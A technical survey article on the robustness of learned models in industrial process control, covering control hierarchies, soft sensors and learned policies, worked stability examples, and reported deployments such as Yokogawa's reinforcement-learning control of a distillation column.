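# Neural network robustness in closed-loop industrial process control

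## The control loop and the places a learned model can take in it

Process control keeps refineries, chemical plants and similar works at the temperatures, pressures, flows and compositions their products need. Instruments measure the process, controllers compare the readings with target values, and valves open or close in response. Engineers have tried neural networks in this loop since at least the 1990s, and a learned model (a model, usually a neural network, with parameters fitted to data) can now be used at almost any point in it. Robustness concerns what happens when the model's inputs are noisy, faulty, unfamiliar or deliberately altered. A wrong output can put a valve in the wrong position, which changes the process and therefore the model's next inputs.

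### Feedback on a distillation column

*Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation* (Kubosawa, Onishi and Tsuruoka, 2022) uses the example of a column that separates methanol from water. A boiler at the bottom, called the reboiler, sends vapour up the column, and a condenser at the top turns it back into liquid. Part of that liquid leaves as product. The rest, called the reflux, runs back down and washes water out of the rising vapour, so more reflux gives purer methanol. Thermometers and flowmeters give readings immediately, but to measure purity, someone has to draw a sample and analyse it. Suppose a result arrives every four hours.

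If the product should be 99.0% methanol, that figure is the set-point, the value the controller has to hold. The laboratory analysis is the sensor, and the controller is the rule that turns a purity reading into a position for the reflux valve. A wetter feed or a cold night is a disturbance, an outside influence that changes the purity. In a closed loop, the rule moves the valve without a person deciding, so measurements determine actions that change later measurements. In advisory mode, the rule only recommends a position, and an operator decides.

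The simplest rule is proportional action, which moves the valve in proportion to the error. The rule is u = k·e + u_b, where u is the valve position, e is the set-point minus the reading, k is a tuning constant and u_b is the valve's position under ordinary conditions. Suppose a wetter feed would cut the purity by 0.6 points if the valve didn't move, and the column settles completely between samples. How much of this loss the controller recovers depends on the loop gain, the factor by which one trip round the loop (purity to reading to valve to purity) multiplies a deviation. At a loop gain of 0.5, the purity settles 0.6 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.4 points below the set-point. Some error remains because a proportional controller holds the valve away from its ordinary position only while there is an error. A higher gain reduces the remaining error, but above a gain of 1 each correction in this slow loop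 produces a larger deviation of the opposite sign at the next sample, and the swings grow until the valve hits its stop. Proportional action therefore recovers less than half of the loss here, however it is tuned.

Engineers noticed the leftover error early. *Control System Design*, by Bernhardsson and Åström, recounts that engineers first corrected it by adjusting the bias u_b by hand, which they called reset, and then built controllers that adjusted it automatically. This automatic adjustment is called integral action. The controller adds up past errors and keeps moving the valve until the error is zero. On the example column, with the same loop gain of 0.5, the errors at successive samples are 0.6, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.075 points. Most industrial controllers combine proportional and integral action, and some add a derivative term that responds to how fast the error is changing, hence the abbreviation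 PID. Integral action brings the difference between the set-point and the reading to zero, even if the reading is wrong.

Those four samples span twelve hours, and for much of that time the column makes methanol below its specification. The slow measurement limits control, since even a better-tuned controller would have to wait for the laboratory. Kubosawa and colleagues explain that, at constant pressure, a cooler column top means purer methanol, so an experienced operator can infer composition from the thermometers and adjust reflux and heating before the laboratory reports.

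### The layers above the valve

A large plant contains hundreds or thousands of such loops, and something has to choose their set-points. AIChE's *Understand Advanced Process Control* (2016) divides plant control into four tiers: field devices (sensors and valves), regulatory control, advanced process control and production control. The tiers differ mainly in speed. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (Himmel, Matschek and colleagues, 2023) describes a regulatory layer, typically of PID controllers, that acts within seconds, and an economic layer at the top that revises its decisions over hours or days.

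Model predictive control (MPC) usually sits between those two. A plant might use it for the column because reflux and reboiler heat each affect the purity at both ends, so two separate PID loops can work against each other. An MPC program has a model of the whole column. At each step, it predicts from the current state how the column would respond over the next N steps to a candidate sequence of valve or set-point moves. It scores the sequence by adding up the predicted distances from the set-points and the sizes of the moves, and searches for the lowest-scoring sequence that stays within the limits on pressure, temperature and valve travel. Then it applies the first move, discards the rest and starts again from the next measurement. A longer horizon N generally gives better moves but takes longer to compute.

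The economic layer, real-time optimisation, calculates which steady state earns the most at today's prices for feed, energy and product, subject to a steady-state model of the plant. It does not consider the path to that state. For the column, the calculation might show that 99.0% is wasteful this week and 98.7% is enough. The layer then sends the MPC new set-points.

Real plants are often simpler than this. According to the lecture slides *Supervisory control*, few plants use real-time optimisation, MPC is established in refining and petrochemicals but much less common elsewhere than people expected around 1990, and manual control is still common. Many sites do the middle layer's work with simpler elements, which *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (Skogestad, 2023) reviews. These include cascades, in which one controller supplies another's set-point, and overrides,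 in which a second controller takes over the valve when the process nears a limit.

All of this is part of the basic process control system, which keeps the plant running. The safety instrumented system is separate, with its own sensors, logic and valves, and brings the plant to a safe state (a "trip") when a limit is crossed. Alhazmi (2026), in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, points out that every layer of the control hierarchy assumes the process is within its design envelope. Outside that envelope, the only automated responses left are alarms and the trip. A trip stops production and forces a shutdown and a restart, the phases in which process-safety incidents concentrate. The later section on process safety practice covers how reliable the safety system has to be. The learned models described next all work within the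 basic process control system.

### Four kinds of learned model

A **soft sensor** estimates an unmeasured quantity from others that instruments measure quickly. On the example column, it would read temperatures, pressures and flows and return a purity every few seconds. A controller can then use that estimate as its reading and adjust the reflux valve. With two components and constant pressure, a single temperature is nearly enough to estimate purity. *Data-based Design of Inferential Sensors for Petrochemical Industry* (2021) studies a refinery depropanizer whose feed contains nine hydrocarbons, so one temperature no longer determines the composition; the refinery's existing sensor uses three of eleven available variables. That study fits linear formulas, but some soft sensors are neural networks. *Neural network algorithm and its application in reactive distillation* (2020) describes one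 that estimated product composition from the temperatures along a column and supplied the result to two controllers. Kubosawa and colleagues warn that soft sensors fitted only to historical records can perform very poorly in situations the records do not contain.

A **forecaster** predicts future values of plant variables from past values and planned actions, and it replaces the model inside MPC. The controller chooses the moves with the best predicted trajectory and sends them to the valves or to the set-points of the PID loops. Himmel and colleagues also allow for hybrids, in which a network supplies only the terms that physics leaves uncertain, such as a reaction rate, and mass and energy balances supply the rest. Such hybrids extrapolate better than purely data-based models.

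One layer up, an **optimiser** searches a learned model for the settings with the best predicted result. The model takes candidate settings and feed conditions and predicts yield, energy use or profit. The optimiser sends the plant only the set-points with the best prediction, perhaps a few times a day, and every loop below then works to reach them, so no single prediction moves a valve directly.

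A **learned policy** is a network that maps measurements directly to control actions, without a search at each step. Engineers usually train it by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. Kubosawa and colleagues compare it with MPC, which solves a similar problem but optimises at every step during operation, over a limited horizon. The policy is optimised before it is used on the plant. Engineers normally train it on a simulator, because an untrained policy will try harmful actions. *Closed-loop training of static output feedback neural network controllers for large systems* (2024) uses a distillation column as its case study.

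What a policy adjusts depends on the layer it works in. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes policies in two layers. In the regulatory layer, some policies tune PID controllers and others contain a PID structure within the network. In the layer above, a policy may write a schedule of set-points for an MPC to carry out. The survey also cautions that standard reinforcement learning does not by itself eliminate leftover error or guarantee stability. A network that reads only the current measurements keeps no sum of past errors, so it has no integral action unless a designer adds it. In the column example, such a network can settle 0.4 points below the set-point, as a proportional controller does.

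### Accuracy, robust outputs and robust loops

Claims that a learned model is "reliable" often run together three properties that need separate evidence.

- Accuracy on test data is the closeness of the model's outputs to the true values on records that the engineers kept out of training.
- Robustness of the network's output is a limit on how far the output can move when the inputs change by a given amount.
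- Robustness of the whole loop is a limit on how far the plant can stray when disturbances, noise and model errors of a given size act on plant, controller and network together.

The third has a standard mathematical form for linear systems. Ramasubramanian, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Safety-Critical Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances*, write w for the disturbance over time and z for the plant outputs that matter, and require the ratio ‖z‖/‖w‖ to stay below a chosen number γ for every disturbance of finite size. The double bars denote the total size of a signal, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values over time. The worst-case ratio is the H-infinity norm of the loop. The bound covers disturbances that an adversary picks, but the designer has to choose γ, and a γ above 1 allows the loop to amplify the disturbance.

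A soft sensor on the example column can look accurate on test records and still make the control loop unstable. For example, a network might get the direction of every purity change right but exaggerate its size threefold. If the purity in the test records stayed within 0.05 percentage points of 99.0%, the network's error on those records would never exceed 0.1 point. But if an integral controller uses the network's estimates, acts once each time the column settles, and is tuned for a loop gain of 0.8 on true purity, the threefold exaggeration raises the gain to 2.4. Each correction then overshoots the set-point and leaves an error 1.4 times as large as the one before, so the column oscillates more and more widely.

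If a network always returned the setpoint of 99.0%, whatever its input, its output would be perfectly robust to noise, faults and attacks. But the controller would then receive no error signal and never move the valve, so every disturbance would reach the product uncorrected. A proof about the network alone therefore establishes little about the plant unless the analysis also includes the controller and the process.

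### The Tennessee Eastman process

Few plant owners will let a researcher provoke oscillations in a working column, so much of the evidence comes from simulators, especially the model of an industrial chemical process in *A plant-wide industrial process control problem* (Downs and Vogel, 1993), which was published as a test case for control technology. Gases react to form two liquid products, G and H, and two side reactions make by-products. A separator and a stripper recover the products, and a compressor returns unreacted gas to the reactor. A controller can manipulate 12 valves and read 41 measurements. The process is real, although the Eastman company changed some details to protect its proprietary rights (*Features of Linear Models that May Compromise Model-Based, Plant-Wide Control Techniques*, 2022).

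The plant is hard to run because the reactions give off heat, the recycle carries every upset back to the start, and the reactor is unstable without control. *Revision of the Tennessee Eastman Process Model*, by Bathelt, Ricker and Jelali, gives 3.16 hours as the longest an uncontrolled run can last from the standard starting point. The simulation stops when the plant crosses a hard limit, such as a reactor pressure of 3,000 kPa or a reactor temperature of 175 °C. Researchers can switch on prepared disturbances, including the loss of a feed and sticking cooling-water valves. The model is still in use more than thirty years after its release, for example in *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (2026).

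In a simulator, researchers can test two controllers against the same disturbance and noise, let them fail as often as they like, and check their diagnoses against a known cause. Security researchers have also used simulation for comparisons. In *On the Feasibility of Distinguishing Between Process Disturbances and Intrusions* (2017), a natural disturbance and an attack on a process variable each shut the plant down after 17 hours and 43 minutes, with almost identical behaviour beforehand. Making test conditions identical takes some care, however. Bathelt and colleagues found that the original code drew measurement noise and random disturbances from one stream of random numbers, and that modern simulation software used up the stream at a rate that depended on its numerical settings. This didn't affect the chemistry, but until the 2015 revision separated the streams, two studies that switched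 on nominally the same random disturbance under different settings were testing different ones.

Success on the simulator is harder to carry over to a plant. Alhazmi's own experiment is a good case. He placed a large reasoning model, a language model that spends extra computation on intermediate steps, above the regulatory loops of the simulated plant, with authority to change set-points and switch on prepared protective components. Across 39 runs the basic loops alone tripped the plant 15 times. With Claude Sonnet 5 supervising at its high-effort setting, it never tripped. That is a fair comparison and a real difference. Yet a fixed table of rules, given the same information, also prevented all 15 trips, because the remedy lay in components that the baseline had left switched off. (The rule table identified the cause in only 2 of the 15 cases, the language model in all of them.)

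The simulated process was also easier to control than a real plant in ways that matter for robustness. Alhazmi injected no artificial sensor or actuator faults. The simulated safety trips respond to the true pressure and level, whereas a real safety system has to rely on instrument readings. The measurement noise follows a well-behaved Gaussian distribution, and the reactor-feed analyser reports every six minutes with a six-minute delay, compared with every four hours for a laboratory sample. Alhazmi states that no published study has measured the gap between simulator and plant for this kind of control. Failure on the Tennessee Eastman process is a good reason to keep a controller away from a real reactor, but success only justifies testing it under harder conditions.

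## How much authority learned models have in running plants

A learned model's authority is how far its output can change the plant before a person or another device checks it. An error that is harmless when the output is only displayed can be dangerous when the same network controls a valve. The four main degrees of authority are displaying an estimate or forecast, advising an operator on a setting, writing set-points within limits, and moving valves directly.

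### Who can stop an error, and how quickly

The liquid level at the bottom of a distillation column shows how much a model's degree of authority matters. Suppose liquid flows into the base at 20 m³ per hour and out through a valve at the same rate. The base can hold another 5 m³ above the normal level before the safety instrumented system trips the plant.

If the model only displays a forecast of the level, a wrong forecast does not directly change the plant. It may lead the operator to make an unnecessary adjustment or omit a necessary one, but while the plant is steady, there is no deadline for spotting the mistake. Advisory mode is similar because the operator can decline a recommendation, but this check is useful only if the operator has some other basis for judging the recommendation. If the operator accepts every recommendation, the system is effectively running in closed loop.

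At the next degree of authority, the model writes the set-point for an ordinary level controller. Suppose engineers let it raise the target by at most 1 m³. If the model wrongly outputs a 3 m³ increase, the limit cuts it to 1 m³. The level controller then raises the column's level by that amount and holds it there, still 4 m³ below the trip. The error stops growing even if nobody notices it, although the wrong level may still waste energy or reduce product quality.

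A model that moves the outlet valve directly has no level controller beneath it. If it wrongly shuts the valve, the 5 m³ fills in 15 minutes. An operator has to see the level rising, work out that the model is the cause and take over the valve by hand before the safety system trips the plant. Limiting the model to a 10% change in outflow helps here too, because the surplus is then at most 2 m³ an hour and the operator has two and a half hours. But the limit also applies when the model is right. If the inflow rises by 20%, the model can raise the outflow by only 10%, and the level climbs towards the trip with the same surplus of 2 m³ an hour.

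Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, similarly divides its AI products into three types. The first proposes set-points to operators, the second enters set-points into existing automatic loops, and the third calculates the valve position itself. Most recent cases from other companies are of the first type.

### Models that advise operators

Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant forecasts alarms and shows the forecasts to control-room operators. TotalEnergies is trying it at its Port Arthur refinery in Texas, on a delayed coker, a unit that heats heavy oil residue until it cracks into lighter products and solid coke. In preliminary results reported by BIC Magazine, a trade publication, the system forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes before the alarm. Express Computer's *Honeywell launches AI-powered Experion Operations Assistant to enhance industrial control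 room decision-making* reports warnings 5 to 10 minutes ahead across the pilots, which also included Chevron.

Twelve minutes of warning is useful on a unit that changes quickly. But neither article gives the number of alarms the system failed to forecast, or the number of forecasts that no alarm followed. Forecasting five alarms out of six would be an excellent record, but operators could not rely on a system that forecast only five out of fifty. False forecasts are also harmful, because an operator who acts on one disturbs a unit that was running normally.

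Other suppliers also leave the decision with operators. Emerson (2026) introduced five AI agents that analyse alarms and faults and recommend actions for power and water plants. It states that operators always retain command. In GlobeNewswire's *Evonik and Imubit launch AI pilot in Singapore* (2026), the chemical company Evonik says its trial of deep-learning models on a live production site is meant to show whether "decision support" can help its staff.

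Evonik has gone further in Europe, where its C4 business (hydrocarbons with four carbon atoms) announced in November 2026 that it had models in live operation at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium, according to the trade magazine Chemical Processing. A detailed simulation can find the cheapest operating conditions for a given feed, but it takes too long to run each time the feed changes. For the project, called COMPAS, Evonik's engineers therefore ran more than a million simulations in advance and built models from the results, combining machine learning with equations for thermodynamics and reaction rates. These models return a recommendation within seconds. Applications include separating 1-butene from a mixed C4 stream by distillation and joining butenes into larger molecules.

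Evonik's researchers reported that daily steam consumption on the 1-butene column fell by an average of 6% after operators began using a dashboard based on the model in late 2024, with the product still within its specification. The figure comes from the plant's owner, but the researchers published it and their method in a journal, *Chemical Engineering & Technology*, which is more than most of the companies in this section have done. The figure compares consumption before and after the dashboard was introduced, so changes in feed, weather or throughput could account for part of the saving.

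In the published method, operators review each recommendation before they adjust anything. Evonik is now developing automatic transfer of the results to the control system, which would remove this review. The review is already only a partial check, since operators can't rerun a slow simulation to verify an answer that arrived in seconds. But they can notice that a recommendation looks wrong for the day's feed, or that an instrument it relies on has been drifting. Once the transfer is automatic, limits and input checks will have to catch those cases.

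### Direct control of a column in Japan

The best-documented case of direct control is a distillation column at an ENEOS Materials (formerly JSR) chemical plant in Japan. A learned policy ran part of it without a break for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The policy came from Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), an algorithm that Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in 2018.

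The column separates two substances with similar boiling points. The policy had to keep the liquid at a suitable level and the products within specification while getting as much of the column's heat as possible from waste heat. Rain or snow could upset the balance by suddenly changing the air temperature. Yokogawa states that neither PID controllers nor advanced process control could manage this part of the plant, so experienced operators had been working out the valve positions and entering them by hand. The company's announcement does not give the number of valves. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026) says there were two and identifies the product as butadiene, but AI agents write that site's articles and no person reviews them before publication.

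Engineers trained and tested the policy in stages before letting it control the valves, in a project that took about eighteen months. They first built a simulator from the plant's design information and trained the policy on it. They then ran the policy against past operating data to see whether it was stable and what it would have done when problems occurred. Next, they gave it live data and checked, among other things, whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. They connected it to the plant only after these checks, and kept the existing interlocks (logic that blocks an action unless set conditions hold) in force. They also planned in advance how to respond if the AI system malfunctioned.

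This order is sensible, and the check by veteran operators amounts to a period in advisory mode before the policy had any authority. The check against past data is weaker than it looks because recorded readings don't respond to the policy's moves, so a policy that would make the real column oscillate can appear stable. Before the live test, only the simulator could reveal that fault, and only to the extent that it resembled the column.

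The products made during the 35 days met their specifications and went to customers. Yokogawa reported that only monitoring was needed and that "basically, no human intervention was required". The word "basically" allows for some intervention, and the company gave no count of interventions.

The test resumed after a scheduled maintenance shutdown. In March 2023, Yokogawa (2023) and ENEOS Materials announced that the policy had controlled the column for almost a year and that the plant would officially adopt it. The policy had worked in winter and summer, as the outside temperature varied by about 40 °C, and the companies observed no problems. The plant kept using the same policy after modifications made during the shutdown. This is the announcement's most interesting result for robustness, because a policy trained on a simulator of the old plant might well have failed on the modified one.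 The strength of this evidence depends on the modifications, which the companies did not describe. Replacing a pump with one of the same size would test the policy very little, whereas a new heat exchanger could change how the column responds to every valve.

The announcement also gives a 40% reduction in steam, but according to a footnote this is relative to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, not the plant's total consumption. The comparison is also with manual control. Operators who set a valve by hand tend to keep a comfortable margin, and almost any automatic controller that holds the level steadily could save some of that extra steam. The companies published no comparison with a simpler automatic controller. The only evidence that one would not have worked is Yokogawa's statement that conventional methods could not do the job.

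Yokogawa called both the test and the adoption world firsts, but the claims cover only AI that changes valve positions directly and, for the adoption, only reinforcement learning. Yokogawa does not describe FKDPP as a neural network in these announcements. The "kernel" in its name refers to a different family of learned models, which calculate an output from how similar the current situation is to sampled earlier ones. The case is therefore good evidence that a plant can give a learned policy direct authority over valves, but only indirect evidence about neural networks.

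### Fadhili, and direct control as a standard function

In October 2025, Yokogawa announced the second large deployment of FKDPP, at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia (Yokogawa, 2025). Several coordinated policies, which Yokogawa calls agents, control the removal of acid gases. In this process, an amine solution absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from the natural gas, and steam then heats the solution to drive out these gases so that the plant can reuse it. Yokogawa again trained and evaluated the policies on a simulator. It introduced them section by section, in three phases, until they controlled the core of the process. It connected them to the existing control system so that the plant's safety functions still applied.

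The reported savings are 10% to 15% of the unit's amine and steam and about 5% of its power. Yokogawa describes these as initial results and says a detailed evaluation is still under way. The Aramco executive quoted in the announcement gives no figures. Yokogawa did not state how long the measurement lasted or what baseline it used. It also did not say which valves or set-points the policies control, or what limits apply to them.

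It also gave no figures for the purity of the treated gas, which are needed to judge the saving. If the policies save steam by circulating less amine, the unit may be running closer to the point where hydrogen sulphide stays in the gas. The owner may want this, since operators often run with more margin than they need. But a smaller margin leaves less time to correct an error, and the published figures don't show whether the plant's margin has shrunk.

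Press coverage makes more confident claims but offers no new evidence. Engineer Live's *AI agency* repeats the same savings and describes the policies as robust enough for "mission-critical" energy applications. Yokogawa more cautiously defines its autonomous control AI as able to handle new situations "to a certain extent".

Direct control of this kind is becoming an ordinary product. In February 2023, Yokogawa began to offer it as a service on edge controllers, small computers installed near the equipment. According to the company's latest announcement, *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), "AI control" and a companion function called "AI estimation" are standard in its main control system from 19 November 2026. Le Fil IA reports that the control function runs in the same controller as the PID loops, and that operators follow it on their usual screens as they would a PID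 loop. A customer would then no longer need a special project to have a learned policy control a valve, and each plant would be responsible for carrying out the kind of staged testing that protected the Japanese column.

### Failures, overrides and time out of service

Yokogawa and its customers have published no count of overrides, failures or hours out of service for either plant. At Fadhili, the company reports "a significant decrease" in manual intervention, so operators still step in sometimes. Their reasons would be more informative than the trend, because an operator might take over to correct a policy that is wasting steam, which is a tuning problem, or to prevent an incident when the level is heading for a trip.

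The dates for the Japanese column also leave a gap. The policy's adoption was announced 437 days after the test started, but the policy was in control for "almost an entire year", so for about ten weeks or more it was not in control. The maintenance shutdown probably explains most of that time, but the companies did not give its length.

Even if the year was as free of problems as they reported, it can rule out only frequent failures. If dangerous failures happen at random at a steady average rate of λ per year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. One clean year is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about three failures a year, and the 35-day test alone with a rate of up to about 31. To show in this way that failures happen less than once in ten years, a company would need thirty clean years on one column,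 or one clean year on each of thirty columns that are alike in the ways that matter. The interlocks and the safety system make each failure less dangerous, but they don't reduce how often failures happen.

Companies could shorten the wait by publishing near misses, since a policy probably needs intervention more often than it causes a trip. Accident records are a poor substitute because they may not show which controller was in use. If a column overfills while a learned policy controls the outlet, investigators may record a high level and a closed valve but not which software closed it. Unless reports identify the controller, a lack of accidents attributed to learned models would be weak evidence that those models rarely fail.

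## How a soft sensor's error becomes the plant's error

When a controller uses a soft sensor's estimate as its measurement, it responds to an error in the estimate just as it would to a real change in the product, so the error changes how the plant runs. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024) describes how engineers usually put a soft sensor into a control loop. They test the model on data held out from fitting, install it in the control system and monitor its estimates for some time. If the estimates stay reasonable, they use them as the loop's measurement. Engineers make all these checks before closing the loop, so the checks show how large the errors are but not how the loop will respond to them.

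### A loop small enough to solve by hand

Let y be the deviation of a product property, such as purity, from its ordinary value, and u the deviation of the valve from its ordinary position. Suppose the plant follows

y(k+1) = 0.9·y(k) + 0.1·u(k),

where k counts the samples. If the valve moves by one unit and stays there, y covers a tenth of the remaining distance at each sample and ends up one unit from where it began. The controller is proportional, u(k) = K·(r − ŷ(k)), where r is the set-point, ŷ is the soft sensor's estimate of y and K is the gain.

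With a perfect estimate, ŷ equals y, and putting the controller's formula into the plant's gives

y(k+1) = (0.9 − 0.1K)·y(k) + 0.1K·r.

The number in brackets is the pole of the loop, the factor that multiplies any deviation from the resting value at each sample. Deviations die out if the pole lies between −1 and 1, which for a positive gain means K below 19. At K = 10 the pole is −0.1, so a deviation of 1 becomes −0.1 and then 0.01. At K = 19 the pole is −1, and the deviation alternates between 1 and −1 indefinitely. The gain limit for the distillation column in the opening section was only 1 because the column settled completely between samples. This plant moves only a tenth of the way to its new resting value in that time, so its limit is much higher.

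From here on, let the set-point r be zero. Any lasting value of y is then an error in the product.

### Bias

Suppose the soft sensor always reads too high by b, so that ŷ = y + b. The loop settles at y = −K·b/(1 + K), which is −0.91b at K = 10. The controller has responded to a surplus that did not exist and pushed the product below the target by almost the full sensor error.

The display gives the operator little warning because it shows ŷ, which is now b − 0.91b, or 0.09b. At K = 2 the product moves by only 0.67b, and the remaining 0.33b appears as a gap between the estimate and the set-point. Tighter control therefore passes more of the bias to the product and leaves less of it visible to the operator. With integral action, the gap disappears and the whole bias reaches the product. If the sensor on the methanol column reads 0.2 points high, the display shows exactly 99.0% while the column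 makes 98.8%.

A soft sensor can have zero average error on test records and still give biased readings in operation. It might read 0.2 points high at one feed composition and 0.2 points low at another, so that the errors cancel in the average. But a plant under control stays near one operating point for days, and the error at that point acts as a bias the whole time.

Only an independent measurement, usually a laboratory sample, can reveal a bias. In many installations, software compares each laboratory result with the soft sensor's estimate and subtracts the difference from later estimates. This works if the two values are from the same moment. Suppose the soft sensor is correct and an operator draws a sample when the purity is 98.6%. The result arrives two hours later, when the purity has risen to 99.0%. Software that compares the result with the current estimate will calculate that the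 sensor reads 0.4 points too high and lower a correct reading to 98.6%. A controller with integral action that holds the reading at 99.0% will then raise the actual purity to 99.4%.

This kind of correction is meant to remove bias, but it is itself a feedback loop and can become unstable. In a thesis on the subject, Griesing Scheiwe simulated the correction with varying delays and sampling intervals, which are common in industry. The existing method gave unstable results, while a more general version that accounted for all the possible sampling times at each step gave stable ones.

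### Noise and the valve

Now let the soft sensor be right on average but add an independent random error n(k) at each sample, with standard deviation σ. This is white noise. The loop becomes

y(k+1) = (0.9 − 0.1K)·y(k) − 0.1K·n(k).

Once the loop has settled, the variance v of y is the same at each sample, so v = (0.9 − 0.1K)²·v + (0.1K)²·σ². At K = 10, the standard deviation of y is about 1.0σ. The valve moves far more because the controller multiplies both the noise and the resulting deviation by ten. The variance of the valve position is K²·(v + σ²), which gives a standard deviation of about 14σ. At K = 2, the standard deviations are 0.28σ for the product and 2.1σ for the valve.

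A low gain looks better on these numbers, but it also weakens the controller's response to real disturbances. A lasting disturbance that would move y by D without control still moves it by D/(1 + K) with control, which is 9% of D at K = 10 and 33% at K = 2. Adding the square of this remaining deviation to the noise variance gives the mean square deviation of the product, which is equal for the two gains when D is about 3σ. If the plant's disturbances are larger than that, the higher gain gives the better product despite the noise. With smaller disturbances, the controller at K = 10 mostly responds to the soft sensor's errors, and this wears out the valve.

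Engineers can ease this conflict with a filter. Suppose the controller uses the average of the new estimate and the previous filtered value. At K = 10, the product's standard deviation falls to 0.71σ and the valve's to 5.9σ, while the controller still leaves 9% of a lasting disturbance uncorrected. But recovery from a sudden upset is slower, with the deviation shrinking by about a third per sample instead of nine-tenths.

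Noise of this kind is therefore the easiest error to tolerate. But much of a neural soft sensor's error comes from inaccurate estimates under particular operating conditions, which may last for hours. Filtering doesn't remove this error, because averaging the same error repeatedly leaves it unchanged, so it acts as a bias in the loop.

### Slope and delay

An estimate can also be wrong about the size of changes. If ŷ = s·y, the soft sensor multiplies every deviation by s, and the pole becomes 0.9 − 0.1K·s. The slope s acts as extra gain, so the loop is stable only if K·s stays below 19. At K = 10, any slope above 1.9 makes the loop unstable, even if the controller is unchanged. A slope near zero leaves the plant almost without control. If the slope is negative, the estimate falls when the true value rises, and the controller pushes the wrong way. At K = 10, a slope below −0.1 makes y run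 away in one direction until the valve reaches its stop.

Many soft sensors also take the valve position, or whatever else the controller adjusts, as an input. Errors can then feed back to the controller without passing through the plant. If the estimate is ŷ(k) = y(k) + c·u(k−1), where c is a small unwanted dependence on the last valve position, the loop at K = 10 becomes unstable once c exceeds 0.047. An error of about 5% of the valve's movement would be hard to notice in records from a week when the valve hardly moved.

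Delay lowers the limit too. If the estimate is correct but one sample old, the controller acts on y(k−1), and the loop becomes

y(k+1) = 0.9·y(k) − 0.1K·y(k−1).

The loop now has two poles, the solutions of z² − 0.9z + 0.1K = 0. When K is above about 2, they are a complex pair with product 0.1K, so each has size √(0.1K). The loop is stable only if that size is below 1, which requires K below 10. One sample of delay therefore lowers the limit on K from 19 to 10, and two samples lower it to about 6.5. A controller with K = 10 settles almost at once without delay, but one sample of delay makes it oscillate indefinitely, with a period of just under six samples.

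This works in favour of soft sensors when they replace something slower. *Soft Sensors for Quality Prediction Using Neural Networks* describes a refinery model that matched laboratory data better than the online analyser did and also removed the analyser's dead time. It concludes from these results that the model may be used in closed loop. The shorter delay supports that conclusion well because it allows a higher gain, but the better match is weaker evidence because it gives little information about the slope.

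The figures for three gains show how the errors compete.

| | K = 2 | K = 5 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a lasting disturbance left in the product | 33% | 17% | 9% |
| Share of a sensor bias passed to the product | 67% | 83% | 91% |
| Standard deviation of the product due to noise | 0.28σ | 0.55σ | 1.0σ |
| Standard deviation of the valve due to noise | 2.1σ | 5.7σ | 14σ |
| Highest slope the loop tolerates | 9.5 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
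| Highest slope with one sample of delay | 5 | 2 | 1 |

Only the top row improves as the gain rises. An engineer who doubts the soft sensor can lower the gain, but the loop will then reject disturbances less well. Lowering the gain makes the loop much more stable but does little to reduce bias, so even a loop that looks steady still needs laboratory checks.

### Small errors with the wrong slope

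The claim that an accurate soft sensor is a safe one is only partly right. People who install soft sensors often rely on it, reasoning that if the estimate is never far from the truth, the controller can never be far wrong. A sensor designed as a counterexample shows which part of this argument holds.

Let the estimate be ŷ = y + ε·sin(y/ε), where ε is a small positive number. The error never exceeds ε, because a sine never exceeds 1. But the slope of the estimate is 1 + cos(y/ε), which equals 2 at the set-point, y = 0. At K = 10 the slope must be below 1.9 for the loop to be stable, so the loop is unstable there. Its pole is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, so a tiny deviation changes sign and grows by 10% at each sample.

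It doesn't grow for long. In full, the loop is

y(k+1) = −0.1·y(k) − ε·sin(y(k)/ε).

The second term is never larger than ε, so each new deviation is at most a tenth of the last one plus ε. Over repeated steps, this bound approaches ε/0.9, or about 1.11ε, from any starting point. In practice, the plant settles into swinging between about 0.79ε and −0.79ε. At that size the estimate is 1.9 times the true deviation, so the average slope over the swing has fallen to the most the loop can tolerate.

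So the argument is right about how far the product can stray, but not about local stability. If ε is 0.05 percentage points of purity, no customer will notice a swing of 0.04 points, but maintenance staff may notice the valve swinging by about 15ε in each direction at every sample.

The limit on the plant's deviation depends on three things outside the network, starting with how the loop is tuned. If the sensor's error stays within ε, the deviation stays within 0.1K·ε/(1 − |0.9 − 0.1K|) once the effect of the starting conditions has died away. This gives 0.67ε at K = 2, 1.11ε at K = 10 and 18ε at K = 18. At K = 18 the loop is close to the limit of stability, so even an accurate sensor's small errors can build up a large oscillation if their signs alternate.

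ε must also be the largest error, not a typical one. *Development of a Soft Sensor for Flow Estimation in Water Supply Systems* reports results for two networks that estimated the flow through a pumping rig from pressure, pump speed and valve angle. On test data, one had a mean relative error of 0.0248% and a maximum of 20.9%. Using the mean as ε would understate how far the plant could stray from its target by a factor of hundreds. The other network, which also received its own previous estimate as an input, had a maximum error of 0.309%.

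And the bound has to hold wherever the plant goes. The threefold exaggeration in the opening section had a small error only close to the target, so the error grew along with the oscillation. With the sine sensor the error stays within ε everywhere. Real test records cover a limited range, so an engineer has to check that the loop stays inside it. At K = 10, if disturbances add at most w to y at each sample, the deviation settles within (ε + w)/0.9. The error bound is useful if that number, and any larger deviation at start-up, lies within the range the records cover. (An attacker who can alter the sensor's inputs need not respect the bound at all.)

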